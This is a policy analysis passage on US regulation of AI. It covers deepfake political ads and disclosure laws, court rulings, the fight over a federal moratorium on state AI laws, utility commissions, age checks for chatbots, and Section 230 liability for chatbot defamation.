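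State laws vary in their penalties and scope. Louisiana's law of June 2026 carries up to two years in prison for leaving out a required warning if the ad damages a candidate's reputation or deceives voters, but it exempts ads about candidates for federal office. In Maryland, a conviction can bring five years in prison, but prosecutors must show that the person acted knowingly or recklessly and intended to influence a vote or something similar. Enforcement is still new. Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB (2026), described a state investigation of Jonathan Lockwood, who had lost a Republican congressional primary, as a test case for a disclosure law that was already two years old.

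No federal law specifically covers AI in political ads. The *AI Ads Act* (2026), a Senate bill from July, would make clear that the existing ban on fraudulently posing as another campaign applies to AI-generated content. The bill is closer to Brennen and Perault's approach than most state laws are, because it builds on an existing offence.

Federal judges have struck down the broader laws on free-speech grounds. In August 2025, Judge John Mendez struck down a California law that would have required platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Later that month, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), he struck down a second law, which restricted the deceptive content itself and had been challenged by a maker of parody videos and others. The court had earlier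 accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections but found the law too broad for that purpose, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures.

In January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park permanently blocked a Hawaii law that made it a crime to recklessly distribute "materially deceptive media" that risked harming a candidate's prospects. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomed the decision as a victory for satire. The law had let people avoid liability by adding a disclaimer, which the court treated as compelled speech, according to the news aggregator Particle.news.

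These rulings don't decide whether a state may require a plain disclaimer on a paid ad, which is a much smaller restriction than a ban. If a judge takes up that question, Brennen's experiment could weaken the state's case. The disclaimers in it hurt the advertiser and didn't improve how viewers saw the person under attack.

### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Travis Ridout, co-director of the Wesleyan project, attributed this gap to Republicans' more favourable view of the technology (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

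Greenwood (2026) noted in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that only 27% of the 220 AI ads the Wesleyan Media Project had identified by 11 October, in 34 states, carried a disclaimer. The rest did not necessarily break the law, since many states require no disclaimer and others require one only for deceptive uses. The true share with disclaimers is probably even lower, because labelled ads are easier to find. One of the project's methods for finding AI ads, described in its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), is to search for disclaimers.

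Several of the most prominent ads made up an opponent's words or invented a scene. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes one by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, in which a fake James Talarico defaces a Bible with a crayon. In Georgia, an ad by a Republican super PAC (an outside group that can spend without limit) showed Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments and carried no disclaimer. A group in Michigan disclosed its use of AI, in writing and aloud, in an ad that showed the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game with a "Death to America" card.

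In Pennsylvania, an ad by the Republican Stacy Garrity made its AI disclosure part of the attack. A fake Governor Josh Shapiro announced that the ad was made with AI, "thanks to big, beautiful data centers", and then talked about his own campaign donations. Brennen's experiment tested a disclaimer presented as a formal notice, so it offers little guidance on the effect of one that a campaign turns into a joke.

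Greenwood cites a poll by the consultants' foundation in which 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. Campaigns made such videos anyway, which suggests they expected the penalty to be small, as Brennen found it to be, or to fall on an outside group instead of the candidate. Ridout thinks that voters who recognise an ad as AI-generated may still absorb its false claims, and that others may stop believing anything.

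Brennen and Perault's prediction that small races would suffer most is harder to judge. The best-known examples came from contests for governor and the Senate, but reporters and researchers watch those most closely and could easily have missed a fake in a county commission race. Higginbotham (2026), in *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri*, found AI ads as far down the ballot as a Missouri House race.

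## State AI laws and liability: what Brennen and Perault have argued

Rules for political ads are a small part of what state legislatures have passed on AI. Each year Brennen's centre, NYU's Center on Technology Policy, counts the technology laws that states have enacted and sorts them into eight categories, which include AI, privacy, children's online safety, data centres and cryptocurrency. In *The State of State Technology Policy* (2024), the centre counted 238 laws in 46 states for 2024. In *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) counted 345 in 48 states for the following year. Both totals cover all technology policy, and a little under half of the laws concern AI.

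| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All technology laws | 238 | 345 |
| AI laws | 107 | 159 |
| AI share | 45% | 46% |

AI's share of technology laws hardly changed, so the number of AI laws grew at about the same rate as technology laws in general. Some of the growth occurred because four more legislatures met in 2025. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years.

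The centre's claim of a 163% rise from 2023 to 2024 compares only the six categories that appeared in both years' reports, according to a footnote, so it is not the rise in the total. The host of a Brookings podcast (2025) left out that qualification and presented the figure as the rise to 238.

The count also gives all laws equal weight, so a law that sets up a study commission counts as much as Colorado's 2024 act on discrimination by algorithms, which covers many industries. For a company worried about compliance, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) is a better guide than the total of 159, because it counts only measures likely to create direct duties for private companies that build or use AI. It lists 20 that legislatures had passed in 2025, a few of which still awaited a governor's decision.

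### Narrow laws and "blockbuster" bills

Brennen told Lima-Strong (2025), in *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy Amid Federal Debate*, that a few "blockbuster bills" get most of the attention while states pass "a whole raft of smaller, more narrow sectoral bills". The smaller bills set up AI commissions, give universities money for AI programmes, ban sexual images made without a person's consent, or require labels on political ads. He also warned against judging states by the bills their legislators introduce. Most of the more than 1,000 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025 did not become law.

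The record of the broad bills supports Brennen. Legislators introduced dozens of "comprehensive" bills on algorithmic discrimination in 2025, and every one failed. Virginia's bill got the furthest, but the governor vetoed it. In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione introduced a bill much like Colorado's, met resistance from his own party and civil society groups, and rewrote it to deal mainly with government use of AI. Brennen suspects that the word "discrimination" put Republicans off. The Future of Privacy Forum's analysts, who counted bills much more strictly, also saw a move away from sweeping frameworks.

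Still, the big bills deserve attention because one law on how companies build powerful models can affect more of the industry than many study commissions. New York's RAISE Act requires safety protocols for the most powerful models. The version before legislators in June 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation.

### Should Congress override the states?

In May 2025 a House committee added a ten-year moratorium to its budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing new or existing AI laws. Brennen criticized the plan in *A Dangerous Plan to 'Win' the AI Race is Circulating*, published in The Washington Post. Perault was not involved in the piece, which Brennen wrote with Zeve Sanderson, one of his co-authors on the archive of election examples.

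Brennen and Sanderson argued that Congress had done very little about AI since the launch of ChatGPT, so the ban would take away the only serious protection Americans had and put nothing in its place. They also valued the states as places to test laws. Dozens of states had debated or passed laws against sharing fake intimate images before Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which made sharing them a federal crime. They thought any federal AI law would be worse without this kind of testing.

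Brennen and Sanderson conceded that some state proposals were misguided and would probably hold back innovation, that state legislators had fewer resources than members of Congress, and that people's rights would vary from state to state. They also conceded that companies would find one set of rules easier to follow. They objected to banning state AI laws without a federal law in place, but did not want to leave AI to the states alone.

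Supporters of the moratorium saw the variety of state laws as a danger in itself. Omaar, in *A Moratorium on State AI Regulation Would Boost U.S. AI Competitiveness*, wrote that a ban would prevent "regulatory fragmentation". *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, explains why fragmentation might hurt small developers most. Developers release one product nationwide, so each new state law adds to the legal work on it. Small laboratories often lack the compliance teams that large ones have for this work. State bills also use phrases with no settled meaning, such as "reasonable protections", so a small firm would have to pay lawyers to guess what the bills require.

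Adam Thierer called the moratorium a "learning period" in testimony to a House committee. Brennen and Sanderson could also use that phrase for letting states regulate AI. Under a moratorium, people would learn how the market develops without state rules, but not which rules work.

Perault has since made a more careful version of the small-developer argument. His biography at Lawfare, a legal affairs site, confirms his post at Andreessen Horowitz and lists him as a senior fellow at Brennen's centre. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, a paper for the firm, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) want states to police harmful uses of AI, such as fraud and civil rights violations, within their borders, and Congress to govern the national market. They object to state laws on how companies develop models.

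The legal argument starts from Congress's constitutional power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this power that a state may not burden that commerce too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. This limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause. Under a test from 1970, judges strike down a state law if its burden on that commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefit.

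In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from cruelly confined pigs. It reasoned that farmers could choose to change all their operations, keep a separate line for California, or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy reply that open-source developers, who publish models for anyone to download, have no such choices because they can't control where people use the models. This does distinguish them from pork farmers, but the argument is much weaker for a company that runs its own chatbot and knows roughly where its customers are.

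Brennen and Perault give weak evidence that state laws are already doing damage. None of their three main examples was in force when they wrote in September 2025. California's was a proposal, New York's governor had not signed the RAISE Act, and Colorado had delayed its law. They also cite a study in which small companies' profits fell by 12% after Europe's privacy law took effect, against less than 5% for large companies. The study suggests that regulation can hurt small firms more than large ones, but it doesn't suggest that fifty different laws are worse than one, because the privacy law applies across the European Union.

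Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, which it calls "Little Tech", and makes money if they grow, so it has an interest in lower compliance costs. That is a reason to check the paper's claims, but Perault's job at the firm doesn't explain all of his views. Before he joined, Perault (2023) had already warned in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* that start-ups could not afford legal costs that Google and Microsoft could.

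Brennen and Perault agree on more than the fight over the moratorium suggests. Both accept state laws against harmful uses, and both want Congress to do more. They differ over what states may do in the meantime. Brennen and Sanderson argue that states must act because Congress has not. Perault and Ramaswamy deny that Congress's inaction gives states authority to pass sweeping laws, although they use the centre's figure of 238 to show how active states have been. Most of the 159 AI laws of 2025 fall outside this disagreement, which is about the few that regulate developers directly.

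Senators voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium from the budget bill, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Brennen thinks one of the main reasons was probably Senator Marsha Blackburn's wish to protect a narrow Tennessee law that restricts the use of artists' likenesses without their permission.

In November 2025 House Republicans considered trying again through the annual defence bill. President Trump issued an executive order in December, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome" federal standard that would override state AI laws. Hayden (2026) points out in *Patchwork or Consensus?* that the framework can't override state laws without legislation, and that Congress had by then rejected two attempts. States continued to legislate, and Louisiana passed its law on election deepfakes that June.

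Brennen and colleagues think Washington's push for a moratorium on state AI laws "appears to have kick-started" efforts in Democratic states, including New York, to pass strong ones. They also expected some Republican states to slow down.

### Rules written for something else

States can influence AI without passing an AI law. Every state has a public utility commission, which oversees monopoly suppliers of services such as electricity. In *The Hidden Regulators* (2025), from NYU's Center on Technology Policy, Brennen and his co-author describe how these commissions have gained power over data centres. They interviewed commissioners and staff in 12 states and identified five kinds of authority: making rules, setting rates, granting permits, planning and advising.

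The commissions regulate the utilities that data centres can't run without, but not the data centres themselves. If a company wants to build a data centre that needs a new power line, the commission may have to approve the line, and it decides how the utility recovers the cost. If all customers share the cost, households help pay for the data centre's line. If the commission sets a special rate for very large users, the company pays more and may build elsewhere.

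Brennen told Pluribus News (*Public utility commissions under microscope as proxy AI regulators*) that public utility commissions are "important, if indirect, regulators of AI". Their influence is indirect because they can affect where a company trains a model and what the electricity costs, but not what the model does. The report advises AI policy specialists to take part in commission hearings, which are often public but hard to find because they are listed under obscure names on clumsy websites. In *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment*, Glosser (2026) counted 27 states with bills pending on how utilities should assess, charge and connect large new users.

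Age-assurance laws, which require sites to check users' ages, fit AI less well. More than 20 US states have them for pornography, and most apply when at least a third of a site's content is pornographic. In June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Texas to enforce its version. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025), which Brennen co-wrote, explains why the threshold makes no sense for a chatbot. Unlike a website, a chatbot has no existing set of pages to classify, because it produces each reply when a user asks, and the same question can get different answers.

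The article sets out three ways to adapt the rules. Companies could offer a separate product for children, but children may find it inferior and leave for something less safe. Companies could instead filter a single product based on the user's verified age, but filters fail, especially against users who try to bypass them. Or regulators could require companies to test their models and report on how they reduce foreseeable harms. This approach suits chatbots better, but it is vague and hard to enforce.

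Brennen and his co-authors expect a mixture of methods for checking users' ages and remain sceptical of all of them. After Louisiana and other states began requiring age checks, some users hid their location and others moved to sites that ignored the law. A determined teenager could avoid age checks on chatbots by downloading an open model and running it at home, where no company can check the user's age.

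California has since taken an approach that relies less on checking ages. An October 2025 law requires chatbot operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell children that they are talking to an AI and suggest a break every three hours. The governor vetoed a stricter bill that might have kept under-18s off chatbots altogether, according to Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*.

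### Who is liable when a chatbot invents a crime?

Brennen and Perault's joint work on liability is a proposal for experiments. The argument about whether existing law protects AI companies is Perault's alone.

That law is Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996. If someone posts a libel on a social network, the victim can sue the person who posted it but usually not the network. The law protects a company only if it provides an "interactive computer service" (such as a website), the lawsuit treats it as the publisher or speaker of the content, and the content comes from somebody else. The third condition is the difficult one for AI, because the statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content as its provider.

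Perault concluded in 2023 that a language model that drafts text is at least partly responsible for it, so Section 230's liability protection usually won't apply. He allowed for exceptions, such as a model that only ranks search results. The law's co-authors, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, have also suggested that it doesn't protect generative AI.

Jess Miers, then at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, disagreed in a 2023 Techdirt article, *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. Courts have held that a service loses protection only if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. They have protected Google's automatic summaries of web pages and its suggested search terms. Miers thinks a chatbot is similar because it responds to a user's request with material derived from other people's writing.

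Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a local accountant, and it falsely answers that she was convicted of embezzlement, a claim that appears on no website. She sues the company.

On Perault's reading, the company meets the first two conditions but not the third, because its own model wrote the sentence. The case goes ahead, but the plaintiff still has to prove defamation. That normally includes showing that the company was at fault, which may be hard because nobody there wrote or saw the claim. On Miers's reading, the user and the writers of the training text supplied the content, so the judge dismisses the case before the company has to defend what its chatbot wrote.

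Miers's argument is weak in this case, even under the test she relies on. The made-up conviction makes the answer unlawful, and neither the user nor any website supplied it. Her reading would work better if the chatbot had accurately summarised a false newspaper story, or if the user had told it to make up a crime. Replying to a reader, Miers accepted that the argument about remixing other people's content "isn't the strongest" and put more weight on the user's prompt, but a plain question about an accountant contains no libel.

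Perault thinks AI companies lack legal immunity but that Congress should give them some, in a separate law that would expire after two years. Companies could share data with researchers, and government-funded committees would review the law's effects. The immunity would not cover cases such as active involvement in federal crimes.

The accountant would probably lose under that law, because defamation is normally a civil claim under state law. She would also be worse off than someone libeled on social media, who can at least sue whoever posted the libel. Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, agrees with Perault about what Section 230 means but rejects his remedy because it thinks companies should be held responsible for harms they create.

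Perault's case for immunity rests on his prediction that, without it, companies facing long lawsuits would cut back "dramatically" on where they offered language models. That prediction has fared badly so far. The law stayed unsettled, but the cutback didn't come, and by 2024 a survey by Common Sense Media, a children's safety organisation, had found that 70% of teenagers had used generative AI. Perault could reply that nobody can count the start-ups that never began, and that companies fear an unsettled law less than a clear defeat in court.

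In *Experimenting with experimentation*, published in January 2024, Brennen and Perault argue that legislators know too little about a new technology to write permanent rules for it. They propose a "policy product trial", in which a government tests a new product and a new rule together for a short time. Participating companies must share data and may get temporary relief from existing law. One of the state bills Perault and Brennen drafted in *Model Legislation for Tech Policy Reform* would use such a trial to test liability rules for generative AI. The bill keeps the time limit and data-gathering of Perault's 2023 plan but makes them part of a state-run experiment.

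Such relief is hard to draft. A companion bill on online violence raises the same problem the accountant would face. Its summary lists defamation among the laws from which companies would get relief, but its text would make companies tell consumers that they can still face civil liability for any losses. Since defamation suits are civil suits, a victim couldn't be sure whether she could bring one.

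Brennen and Perault acknowledge that earlier "sandboxes", which relax rules while companies test products, have a weak record. Few companies have joined the American ones. A study of Britain's financial sandbox found that firms in it raised 15% more capital over the next two years, but that finding is about investors and doesn't show whether customers were safe. Despite this record, states have kept trying. Texas and Delaware created new sandboxes in 2025, and Utah made the first agreement under its own AI law.

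Brennen has not taken up Perault's plan for federal immunity in any of the eight policy pieces that NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics lists for him from December 2024 to December 2025. None is mainly about liability, so it would be wrong to attribute the plan to him.

Perault also predicted that Congress would do nothing and leave the matter to the courts, and this prediction has been more accurate. The parents of two teenage boys who killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots have sued OpenAI and Character.AI. Their lawyers argue that the chatbots are defectively designed products. In 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case against Character.AI. The accountant would have trouble making the same argument, because her complaint is about a sentence, not an unsafe design.
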